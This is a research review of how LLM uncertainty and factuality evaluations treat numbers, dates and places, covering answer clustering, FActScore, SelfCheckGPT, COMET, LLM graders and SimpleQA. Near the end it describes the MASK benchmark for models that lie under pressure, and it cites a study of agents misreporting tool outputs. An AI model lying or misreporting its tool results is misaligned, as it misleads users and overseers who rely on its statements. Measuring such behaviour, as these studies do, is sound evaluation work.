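A language model can read number words and unusual formats without a hand-written pattern for each. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) uses one to cluster answers in a method for finding the ambiguous phrases in a question. The prompt contains the question, a numbered list of answers and a set of rules. The main rule is that two answers belong together if and only if they refer to the same entity, fact, number or date.

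The prompt illustrates this rule with pairs of answers:

| Answers | Cluster |
|---|---|
| "1992" and "nineteen ninety-two" | Same |
| "22 episodes" and "22" | Same |
| "Paris" and "paris, france" | Same |
| "22" and "23" | Different |
| "1990" and "2014" | Different |

All refusals go into one separate cluster. The model assigns each answer to exactly one cluster, so its output is always a valid set of clusters. The clusters may still depend on the order in which the answers are listed, and the list can be long. If a question has two ambiguous phrases with three readings each, and the method samples five answers for every combination, the model has to sort 45 answers at once.

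These rules address the false split between the same number written in digits and in words, and the false merge of neighbouring numbers. They don't set a tolerance or cover approximate amounts, ranges or unit conversions, and they don't specify whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" refer to the same date. The rules leave these cases to the model, which may handle them differently from one question to another.

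Lee and colleagues don't report how accurately the model follows the rules. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, their method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.607 for an earlier method. Both methods used a language model to cluster answers, so clustering can't explain the gain. In another test, where the only possible answers were the three NLI labels, leaving out the clustering step changed the AUROC from 0.777 to 0.781 with GPT-5.4-mini and made no difference with two Gemini models. That is reassuring for simple labels, but the test didn't cover dates or amounts. The AmbigQA answers were also unusually easy to cluster, because the prompt limited them to five words.

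Other studies that cluster with language models offer only indirect evidence. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts grouped the answers in 100 lists of five answers each and gave each list a confidence score based on the groups. The language models' scores matched the experts' exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%. But different groupings can lead to the same score, so the 66% doesn't measure the accuracy of the clusters. The POTATO comparison is more direct, but GPT-4o-mini didn't use these rules there.

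Written rules can also cause errors. For medical answers, *Calibrated?* (2026) uses a prompt that groups together recommendations of the same drug. Taken literally, this rule would group a 5 mg dose with a 50 mg dose. The researchers argue that there can be several valid ways to group the same answers, and leave a larger check by experts to future work.

The language model could convert "eleven billion dollars" to a number and a currency and leave the comparison to a program. The conversions would be easy to check by hand, and the program would apply the same tolerance to every question of one type.

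### Distances instead of clusters

Once a program has parsed the answers, it can measure how far apart they are instead of deciding whether they match. Liang and colleagues allow for both options in their survey, where a comparison can return an equivalence label or a graded score. The distance would depend on the type of answer:

- For an amount, it could be the relative difference.
- For a year, it could be 0 if the years are equal and 1 otherwise, or the number of years between them if the question allows an approximation. A percentage error such as sMAPE would not work for calendar years.
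- For a location, it could be the great-circle distance.

To combine distances in one aggregator, a program has to put them on a common scale, for example from 0 (the same answer) to 1 (an entirely different answer). *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of such measures, suggests distances that are small when one item is an acceptable substitute for another. This is useful here because the distance can then depend on the question.

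One suitable aggregator is Rao's quadratic entropy, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses to measure how much the responses of language models vary. It is the average distance over all ordered pairs of the K answers, including each answer paired with itself:

Q = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

If every distance is 0 or 1, Q is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, are different.

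The following three-answer example is an illustration with an invented scale, not a published result. The answers are amounts in millions of dollars, and a difference of 5% or more counts as entirely different:

d(a, b) = min(1, 20 |a − b| / max(a, b))

For the answers 500, 504 and 508, the pairwise distances are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.31. Each pair counts twice, so Q = 2 × 0.63 / 9 = 0.14. If the third answer is 900 instead, the distances are 0.16, 1 and 1, and Q is 0.48.

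| Answers | Semantic entropy, 1% tolerance | Rao's quadratic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, 504, 508 | 0 or 0.64, depending on order | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 500, 504, 900 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.39 |

With hard clusters, a model that sometimes answers 500 and sometimes 508 can get the same uncertainty score as one that sometimes answers 500 and sometimes 900. The other three scores distinguish these cases and don't depend on the order of the answers.

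Kernel language entropy in the table uses 1 − d as the similarity. A yes-or-no tolerance wouldn't work in the same way here, because the matrix must not have negative eigenvalues. If 500 matches 504 and 504 matches 508 but 500 doesn't match 508, the matrix of matches has the eigenvalue 1 − √2, or about −0.41. Nikitin and colleagues describe a construction that avoids this. They treat the answers as points in a graph, weight the connections by similarity, and compute the kernel e^(−tL), where L = D − W, W is the matrix of weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight at each point. This kernel has only positive eigenvalues, even if the matches are not transitive. Their method can also average several kernels, so a program could combine one based on parsed values with one based on an NLI classifier. They didn't try this combination, and all their similarities come from NLI.

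The last column of the table follows the closest published method. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each sampled answer to a structure that suits the task, such as a label or a set, and choose a distance for that structure. They then look for the answer with the smallest average distance to the samples and use that average, the minimum Bayes risk, as the uncertainty score. In the first row, the best answer is 504, with an average distance of 0.11.

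The score is a lower bound on the samples' average error, because no answer, including the correct one, has a smaller average distance to the samples. In the bridge example, where five answers give 1988, three give 1989 and two give 1990, the minimum average difference is 0.7 years, so the samples must be wrong by at least 0.7 years on average, whatever the correct year is. A low score doesn't guarantee that the answers are accurate, because a model can repeat the same wrong year ten times.

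Tomov and colleagues tested four models on five structures, with 20 samples per question. Their score predicted answer quality better than semantic entropy and the other baselines on four of the structures: sets of answers, summaries converted to graphs, embedded translations and probability distributions. On the fifth, single answers to TriviaQA, it was only competitive with the baselines. This is unsurprising, because when the distance between answers is either 0 or 1, the score is just the share of samples outside the largest cluster. Tomov and colleagues mention numerical ratings as a motivation, but none of the five structures has a distance for numbers, dates or places.

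Another graded method keeps clusters but lets an answer belong partly to several of them. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calculates the degree of membership from text embeddings, so if "1988" and "1989" have nearly the same embedding, they will also have nearly the same memberships.

If each type of answer had its own distance measure, the scores would have to be comparable across types. AUROC ranks all questions by one score, so 0.14 for an amount should mean about the same risk of error as 0.14 for a place. The 5% limit in the illustration is arbitrary, and a limit of 10% would halve the small distances. Researchers would have to set the scale for each type separately, using questions with known answers, before evaluating the types together.

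## Altered numbers, dates and places in factuality scores

A biography or a drug leaflet makes dozens of claims, so a factuality score for a long text has to combine many verdicts into one number. The checker may miss a wrong dose, and even if it catches the error, one wrong claim among many correct ones may barely lower the average.

### Splitting, checking and averaging

The usual method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*:

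1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. Look up each fact in a source such as Wikipedia, and mark it as supported or unsupported.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total.

A text with n facts scores f = (1/n) Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if the source supports fact i and 0 if it doesn't. Human annotators first did this for biographies written by ChatGPT, which had about 35 facts each and an average score of 58%. Language models can now split a text into facts and check each one.

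Splitting an answer into separate facts makes a wrong number harder to overlook. One generated biography said that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. If the date is part of a separate fact, the correct text around it can't raise that fact's score. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) reports a test in which researchers changed a few words in every sentence of some reference summaries. BERTScore and a word-overlap score hardly fell, while a score that checks individual facts fell significantly.

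The average gives every fact the same weight. Suppose a leaflet makes 20 claims about a drug, and the only wrong one gives the dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The score is 19/20, or 95%. It would also be 95% if the only error were the drug's approval year. If the model adds another 20 correct claims, the score rises to 39/40, or 97.5%, although the dose is still ten times too high. Min and colleagues list equal weights among the assumptions of their method, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the equal weights.

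The checker's own errors make a single wrong dose even harder to detect from the score. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, an error-free leaflet also scores 95% on average. Min and colleagues report that their automatic scores came within 2% of the human ones, but this compares averages, in which missed errors and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out. For medical text, it is safer to also look at the list of rejected claims, or to fail any text with a wrong dose.

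Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity's search-based assistant, and 10 of them contradicted a Wikipedia sentence on a number, date or name.

### Comparing a text with other samples

If there is no source to check against, a program can compare the text with other answers from the same model. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested five methods of doing this. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages, mostly about people, and 20 further samples for each passage. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. Each method scores a sentence by how inconsistent it is with the samples, and a passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

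| Variant | Comparison with each sample | Detection of inaccurate sentences | Correlation with human passage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence | 82.0 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | Answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Word counts | Finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all samples | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| NLI | Estimates the probability of a contradiction | 92.5 | 74.1 |
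| Prompt | Asks a language model if the sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 78.3 |

Detection is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score 73.0. The two variants that judge support or contradiction scored highest. But Manakul and colleagues don't separate wrong numbers or dates from other errors, so the table doesn't show which variant detects them best.

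BERTScore barely changes when a number is altered, so the BERTScore variant will probably miss many wrong years. The word-count variant responds to the year itself. A year that appears once in the passage but in none of the samples has a count of 1, while a year that appears once in every text has a count of 21. This may partly explain why such a simple method did better than BERTScore. But it would also flag "twenty" if all the samples contained "20".

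*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports how often two checks caught AI agents misreporting what a software tool returned, with separate figures for wrong counts. A self-consistency check, which relies on agreement between the model's repeated answers, caught 52% of the wrong counts and 41% of other wrong facts. A program that compared each statement with a stored record of the tool's output did much better, catching 88% of the wrong counts and 89% of other wrong facts.

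In a long text, one false claim can also make the next one look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy for false claims in long texts written by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. Chakrabarti doesn't single out numbers, but a wrong birth year could have this effect, because every age calculated from it would be consistently wrong.

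### COMET and the translations it scored highest

Machine translation researchers noticed the problem with numbers before most of these methods existed. COMET is a neural network, trained on human quality ratings, that scores a translation by comparing it with the original and with a human translation. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for its weaknesses by searching for the translations it scores highest. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations from a translation model, used COMET to score each one against the others, and picked the one with the highest average score. They then checked the chosen translations for errors.

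One winning translation changed the year a musician named Green left his band from 1970, in the German source, to 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the search with BLEU and chrF++, two older scores that count shared words or characters, and checked the numbers in the winning translations by hand. About 4.5% of the numbers were wrong in translations chosen using BLEU or chrF++, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version.

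They also made small changes to translations that were correct and measured how much the 2020 version's score fell. The table shows the average drop for German-to-English translations.

| Change | Number | Person's name | Ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit or letter replaced | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| Whole number or word replaced | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |

A misspelled noun lowered the score eleven times as much as a wrong digit, although readers can usually still understand the noun but cannot notice the wrong digit. When Amrhein and Sennrich compared a machine translation with two human translations instead of the samples, all the drops were larger, but a wrong digit still lowered the score only a tenth as much as a misspelled noun.

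An earlier test found that COMET mostly prefers a correct translation to one with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because COMET lowers the score for a wrong number, but by so little that slightly better wording elsewhere in the sentence can make up for it.

Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET on its original 640,000 examples plus about 61,000 altered translations. Most of the alterations changed a number or misspelled a name, and they subtracted a fixed penalty from the human rating of each altered translation. With the largest penalty, several kinds of number error lowered the score more than the same change to a noun, but replacing a single digit still lowered it much less. The F1 score for matching numbers in the winning translations rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for German to English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for English to German.

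The retrained version reaches 92.7%, above chrF++ at 91.2% but below BLEU at 93.9%, so the researchers are slightly too harsh when they conclude that it still can't beat the older scores. They suspect that the pretrained network inside COMET represents different numbers so similarly that later training can't easily separate them. Their study covers only two languages and early versions of COMET, but Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus had similarly little success when they trained SAS on pairs of numbers.

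### One altered detail in a correct answer

Recent tests of LLM checkers use the same kind of alteration. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers. They had a language model write a paraphrase and four increasingly wrong versions of each answer. In one example, the date of the American Declaration of Independence changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August 1776, and then to 5 August 1781.

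They compared single language models that judge the whole answer with checkers that split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. The scores of the claim-by-claim checkers followed the number of errors more closely, with correlations between −0.82 and −0.87, compared with −0.62 to −0.74 for the single judges. A perfect score would have a correlation of −1. Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the text and an NLI classifier did the comparing.

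This test favours claim-by-claim checkers, because they count errors and the researchers created the levels by adding errors. A judge that gives a very low score after the first wrong date would correlate less with those levels, even though it detected the error. The researchers also don't break down the results by error type, so readers can't tell how well the NLI classifier handled dates, which such classifiers often misread.

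*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) does report results by type. Its evaluator, GPT-5.2 with detailed instructions, is designed for assistants that answer questions about meetings. It reads the transcript, the question and the answer, then scores the answer's faithfulness to the transcript and its completeness, each from 1 to 5.

To test the evaluator, the researchers selected 239 answers from 20 meetings. Each answer had scored at least 4 on both scales. GPT-5.2 inserted one factual error into each answer and quoted the transcript passage that contradicted the error. The evaluator then scored the altered answers, and an error counted as caught if either score fell to 3 or below.

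| Inserted error | Answers | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed timing or order of events | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Statement attributed to the wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 98% |
| Reversed claim | 58 | 55 | 95% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Changed number | 56 | 44 | 79% |

Changed numbers were the hardest errors to catch, accounting for 12 of the 20 misses in the paper's table. The count is 14 in the paper's text, which would lower the detection rate for changed numbers from 79% to 75%. Khairy and colleagues explain that these errors are often a single wrong digit in an otherwise correct and well-organised answer. At a 79% detection rate, the checker would miss the leaflet's wrong dose about one time in five, which would raise the leaflet's expected score from 95% to about 96%.

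All 20 answers with missed errors scored exactly 4. Khairy and colleagues take this to mean that the evaluator detected some loss of quality. That may be true of answers that had scored 5 before, but an answer that already had a 4 may not have lost anything.

The perfect result for timing comes from only 12 cases, so the true rate could be below 80%. The timing errors concern the order of events in a meeting rather than calendar dates. GPT-5.2 also inserted the errors it later looked for, so it may have chosen ones that it recognises easily.

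*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a paper on errors that spread through a chain of AI agents, shows how much the detection of altered figures depends on the model. The table gives the share that each of four models caught at the first stage.

| Model | Dollar amounts (270) | Large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 49% | 37% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 56% | 98% |
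| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86% | 81% | 98% |

The best model missed 39 of the 270 wrong dollar amounts. All four models did better on percentages, so a single detection rate for "numbers" can be misleading.

### Numerical claims with evidence

A useful test of a checker has to measure how often it accepts correct numbers as well as how often it catches altered ones, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every altered number. Aarnes and Setty (2025) provide data for both in *NumPert*. They used 260 true and 604 false political and social claims about numbers, all investigated by professional fact-checkers, together with the evidence. They altered the numbers with a program, checked the results by hand, and asked language models to label each claim true or false.

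One experiment used two versions of 213 true claims, both with the numbers written as words. One version kept the correct value, and the other raised it by 10%. The table shows how often each model accepted each version. The last column is the difference, which would be 100 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores the number.

| Model | Accepts correct number | Accepts number 10% too high | Difference |
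|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 43.2% | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 26.8% | 54 |
| o3 | 77.5% | 15.0% | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 77.0% | 13.6% | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.9% | 41.2% | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 85.0% | 21.8% | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 16.4% | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.8% | 17.4% | 54 |

Aarnes and Setty emphasise a different comparison, between the share of altered claims that a model rejects and the share of original claims that it accepts. For GPT-5 these are 86% and 76%, which they report as a gain of 10 points. But GPT-5 also rejected nearly a quarter of the original claims, which were true, so it would probably have rejected some of the altered claims even if they had not been altered.

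Larger changes were easier to detect. When a random number with the same number of digits replaced the original, GPT-5 rejected 89% of the claims and Gemini without reasoning rejected 97%. Some generated errors resemble these replacements. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 false numerical answers from the HaluEval benchmark and found that most had as many digits as the correct value. But HaluEval's creators induced these errors deliberately, so the errors may not be typical of those that models make on their own.

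The models also rejected correct claims for being imprecise. When Aarnes and Setty replaced exact values with ranges that contained them, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for 25 percent, the share of claims that Gemini without reasoning accepted fell from 83% to 44%. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 80% to 55%, and GPT-5's from 76% to 73%. A factuality score from one of the stricter models would therefore penalise some answers for giving a correct range.

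The largest failures in the study involve unusual edits. GPT-5 accepted 80% of claims whose digits the researchers had replaced with "#" signs, and two thirds of claims in which they had put a minus sign before a percentage. The models often treated the "#" signs as placeholders and the minus sign as a typing error. The abstract reports a drop in accuracy of up to 62%, which matches Gemini's result on the hidden digits. But a claim with hidden digits doesn't state a wrong number, and "cannot be verified" would be a better label for it than "false", so the 62% figure is weak evidence of how well checkers detect wrong numbers.

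### Checkers that reason about the claim

Defenders of newer checkers can argue that the weaknesses of COMET and BERTScore no longer matter, because a language model reads the claim and the evidence and checks whether they agree. Good evidence supports this argument. COMET scores barely changed when a digit was wrong, while GPT-5 rejected 86% of the claims that were off by 10%. Reasoning also halved the share of these claims that Qwen3-32B accepted, with almost no drop in the share of correct claims it accepted. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, FBI, in which LLM judges missed more than half of the deliberately damaged answers. The GPT-5.2 evaluator missed 8% of the errors in its test, though the two tests used different material.

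Reasoning doesn't always help, however. It lowered Gemini's acceptance of correct numbers by 8 points and didn't improve its detection of wrong ones. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark of existing hallucinations in Chinese and English text, also reports that reasoning and web search improve detection only somewhat.

Aarnes and Setty found that Gemini and Qwen both averaged about 880 tokens of reasoning for wrong verdicts, compared with about 640 and 400, respectively, for correct ones. They attribute the longer reasoning to overthinking, but difficult claims could cause both the long reasoning and the mistakes. One of their examples doesn't fit their explanation very well, because they criticise the model for not rejecting a claim that is true as printed. The claim is that young people took up more than 1 million of over 2 million jobs, and the evidence gives 1.1 million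 out of 2.5 million.

If the instructions don't set a tolerance for numerical differences, a reasoning model has to choose one. In one case, the claim gave $330,000 and the evidence $300,000. With the basic prompt, the model classed the difference as minor and accepted the claim. When the prompt included examples of altered numbers, it classed the same difference as significant and rejected the claim. Either verdict could be reasonable, depending on what the number is for. The examples also made the checker stricter in general. With them, Gemini with reasoning caught 88% of the misplaced minus signs instead of 59%, but accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims instead of 72%.

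In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to reject correct text. Their benchmark has 519 summaries, some with a deliberate error, and the checker has to name the type of error or report that there is none. GPT-5 labelled only 41% of the correct summaries as free of errors, compared with 80% for o3. For errors in circumstances, such as the time or place of an event, GPT-5 identified 62% and o3 59%. A much smaller Llama model that Bai and colleagues trained for the task identified 79% of these errors and passed 89% of the correct summaries. The percentages imply only 29 errors in circumstances, and a model that notices a wrong place but calls it the wrong kind of error gets no credit. Still, training on specific error types seems to help more than general ability does.

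Nearly all these checkers have stronger successors, so current checkers probably miss fewer altered numbers. There is less evidence about places, because none of the tests by error type measures them separately. Bai and colleagues group places with times and other circumstances, and the other studies either count them as names or have no category for them. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, labels wrong dates, numbers and locations separately, so researchers could use it to measure how often a checker catches each one.

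## Automated graders in factual and safety evaluations

A benchmark of short questions tests one fact per answer, so a grader that misreads a date misgrades the whole answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark of this kind, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, and 32.8% of the answers are dates, 15.3% are numbers and 9.9% are places. SAS, an early automatic grader, would compare such answers without using the question. SimpleQA instead uses an LLM grader, a ChatGPT model that reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then grades the model's answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

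To make grading easier, the question writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", so that each question made clear how precise the answer should be. ChatGPT classifiers also flagged questions that didn't specify a unit.

### SimpleQA's rules for numbers, dates and places

The grader's prompt requires a number to be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference answer. If the reference is "120k", "115k" and "124k" are correct because they round to 120k, while "113k" is incorrect. That is a tolerance of about 4% in either direction. But if the reference is 8,282, only 8,282 is correct. The tolerance depends on how many digits the question writer recorded, which may have little to do with how exact an answer needs to be.

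Reference answers that end in zeros are ambiguous. One question asks how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913, and the reference answer is 200. A model replied that she classified three per minute, or 180 per hour. That is correct if 200 has one significant figure, which allows anything from 150 to 250, but wrong if it has three. One example in the prompt also breaks the prompt's own rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m.

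The prompt has no specific rule for dates, although they are the most common type of answer. The general rules cover the simple cases. An answer of "1989" is incorrect if the reference is "1988", because the two contradict each other. If the question asks only for a year and the reference is a full date, the year alone is enough.

The rules are less clear when the question asks for a full date and the model gives only the year. Under the grade definitions, this answer should count as not attempted, because it neither contains the reference nor contradicts it. But one of the prompt's examples marks the partial answer "Malia" as incorrect when the reference names both of Barack Obama's daughters. The same conflict arises if a model answers "California" and the reference is "San Francisco".

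The difference between the two grades affects the benchmark's main score:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. A model with 40 correct and 60 incorrect answers has an F of 0.40. If the grader reclassifies ten incomplete dates from incorrect to unattempted, F rises to 0.42.

For places, the prompt accepts "San Francisco" when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city. It has no rules for alternative names, neighbouring towns or larger regions, so those verdicts depend on the grader's knowledge of geography.

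### Accepted ranges in SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 questions and revised the grader. To find the grader's weak points, they had it grade each response ten times at a high temperature, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Approximately correct numbers were a recurring problem.

They replaced the significant-figure rule with a range written into each numeric reference answer. The width depends on the type of number:

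| Type of number | Accepted range | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and inherently exact values | Exact value only | 89 |
| Measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | About ±1% | 84 |
| Large measurements and totals above 10,000 | About ±5% | 12 |
| Identifiers, codes and data errors | None | 16 |

One question is how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions and agencies in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a model answered 8,333. Under the original rule, the grader compares all four digits and marks the answer incorrect. Under the new rule, it accepts any answer within 1% of the reference, or from 8,199 to 8,365, so it marks 8,333 correct because that is only 0.6% too high. If the question writer had recorded the reference as "8,300", with two significant figures, the original rule would also have accepted 8,333.

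The table shows this answer and five others. The first four are real responses, and the last two are examples from the prompts.

| Reference | Answer | Difference | Original rule | New range | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,282 volunteers | 8,333 | 0.6% | Incorrect | 8,199 to 8,365 | Correct |
| 2,111,578 visitors | 2,111,532 | 0.002% | Incorrect | 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 | Correct |
| 105 km | 103 km | 1.9% | Incorrect | 103 to 107 km | Correct |
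| 1 year, 161 days | 1 year, 162 days | 1 day | Incorrect | 160 to 162 days | Correct |
| 120k citations | 124k | 3.3% | Correct | 118k to 122k | Incorrect |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 m | 1.2% | Correct | 1.72 to 1.74 m | Incorrect |

The original grader rejected an answer that was off by 46 visitors in two million and accepted one that was off by 4,000 citations in 120,000. The new rule reverses both decisions, which seems right.

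The fourth row shows the kind of off-by-one error that Abbood and colleagues found to be common. P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India from 12 July 1985 to 20 December 1986. That is 1 year and 161 days, or 162 if both the first and last days count. The accepted range includes both figures, but it also includes 160, which neither count gives.

The ranges don't always follow the stated percentages. A strict 1% range around 105 km would still exclude 103 km. The question about visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 asks for the "exact number", yet the accepted range is more than 200,000 wide.

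Coordinates are in the ±1% group, but for the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738°, Haas and colleagues set a much narrower range, from 33.7586° to 33.8022°. This was sensible, because a percentage of a longitude is no more meaningful than a percentage of a calendar year. One percent of that longitude is about 36 km on the ground, while their whole range is less than 5 km wide.

This problem doesn't affect calendar years if they count as dates, because only answers classified as numbers get a range. For dates, Haas and colleagues instead checked by hand whether the reference answer was as detailed as the question required, and corrected it where it wasn't.

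Two other changes affect dates. The grader used to mark "either 1988 or 1989" as incorrect because it includes a wrong year, but under the new prompt it marks the answer as not attempted unless the model settles on one year. The new grader also ignores details beyond the direct answer if they don't contradict the reference. For example, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam until 27 May 1949, but added that he served until 1950. Claim-level scoring would count the second date as an error, but the new grader ignores it.

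SimpleQA Verified uses embeddings only to remove similar questions. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and a cosine cut-off of 0.77 identified them as near-duplicates. Ignoring the place name is useful for finding duplicates, but it would be a serious fault in a grader.

The ranges raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on 1,073 questions. Gemini attempted almost every question, so this amounts to about 20 more correct answers. Only 96 questions in the table of number types have a range wider than the exact value. If the counts refer to roughly the same questions, the ranges changed the verdict on about one in five of those 96. The 1.9-point gain is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and o3 on the final benchmark, which is 0.4 points.

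A higher score doesn't show that the grading improved, since a more lenient rule would also raise it. Haas and colleagues don't report how often either version of the grader agrees with human labels. Their examples support the change but come from cases they selected.

The new reference answers also make the dataset harder to use with other graders. The UN reference now reads "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". An exact string comparison would reject "8282", and a rule that searches for the answer inside the reference would accept "8199" but reject "8333", though both are in range. An embedding of the reference would represent all three numbers and the words between them.

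### How often the graders are wrong

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. They don't separate the answers by type. If the sample had the same mix as the benchmark, about 46 of the 300 had a numeric reference, so the grader's error rate on numbers could be between zero and 4%.

A second check suggests that the grader is stricter than this. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 were right. More than a quarter of the rejections were therefore mistakes, but the grader rejected only about 1.6% of the right answers, because nearly all of the annotator's answers were right. Wei and colleagues didn't check the 944 accepted answers for errors.

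Seven of the other 41 answers were incomplete, such as a year when the question asked for a month and year. Both the grader and the researchers counted these as wrong. Another six contradicted the annotator's own source. The remaining 28 revealed faults in the benchmark that no grader could fix. The paper's examples of these all involve numbers or dates. One question didn't specify whether it meant the driving or the flying distance between two cities. Two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's Rolls-Royce was on show at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year had two right answers.

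Rule-based checkers are much stricter than model graders. In the hand check by Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match wrongly rejected more than three times as many answers as a GPT-4 grader did. One reference answer in SimpleQA Verified is "30 years." with a full stop, so strict exact match would reject both "30" and "30 years". Another is "June 24, 1896", which doesn't match "24 June 1896". Removing punctuation would fix only the "30 years" mismatch.

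SimpleQA itself uses string matching in one experiment. Wei and colleagues asked models the same question 100 times, grouped the responses by string match, and tested whether the share of the most frequent answer matched its accuracy. If a model gives the right date all 100 times, half the time as "October 23, 2018" and half as "23 October 2018", its measured frequency is only 50%. Wei and colleagues found that o1-preview's frequencies were close to its accuracy, but counting equivalent answers separately could shift that result, especially since about a third of the answers are dates.

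More recent evidence on LLM graders comes mainly from tests with deliberately inserted errors. Khairy and colleagues, for example, changed numbers in answers to test a GPT-5.2 evaluator. That task was harder than grading SimpleQA because the evaluator had to find the error in a longer answer and check it against a transcript.

### Numbers in an honesty test

Safety evaluations can also depend on whether two numbers match. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether models lie under pressure. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to convince someone. MASK has 1,500 cases, and each concerns a fact that is either a yes-or-no matter or a number, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The evaluation works as follows:

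1. Give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to make a false statement.
2. Ask the model about the same fact several times without the incentive, to establish its belief.
3. Have a language model extract the value from each response.
4. Compare the extracted values with a program.

Ren and colleagues considered having a language model judge directly whether the statement and the belief match, but found this unreliable and hard to interpret. MASK therefore uses a language model to read the answers and ordinary code to compare them, without using embeddings.

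According to the documentation of Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public reimplementation, the program widens the lower and upper bounds of each numeric estimate by 5%, as in the original code, and then checks whether the estimates overlap. If it widens both values, they can differ by about 10% and still match. Suppose a model believes that the poverty rate was 11.4% but states 10.4% under pressure. The belief becomes a range from 10.8% to 12.0%, and the statement a range from 9.9% to 10.9%. These ranges overlap, so the program counts the model as honest. If the model had stated 10.3%, the ranges would not quite overlap, and the program would record a lie.

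Such a tolerance is reasonable for statistics that a model can reproduce only roughly. It would be far too loose for years, because it would count a stated year of 1800 as matching a believed year of 1988. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Inspect Evals mentions an exception for years, but the omission would matter only if some of the numeric facts are dates.

A stricter tolerance could raise or lower the measured rate of lying. If the program wrongly treats a model's statement as different from its belief, it records a lie that the model didn't tell. But the program also compares the model's repeated belief answers with each other in the same way. If it wrongly treats those as different, it records that the model has no stable belief, and the statement can't count as a lie. Inspect Evals relaxed its consistency check for numeric beliefs in November 2025, so scores from before and after may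 not be comparable.

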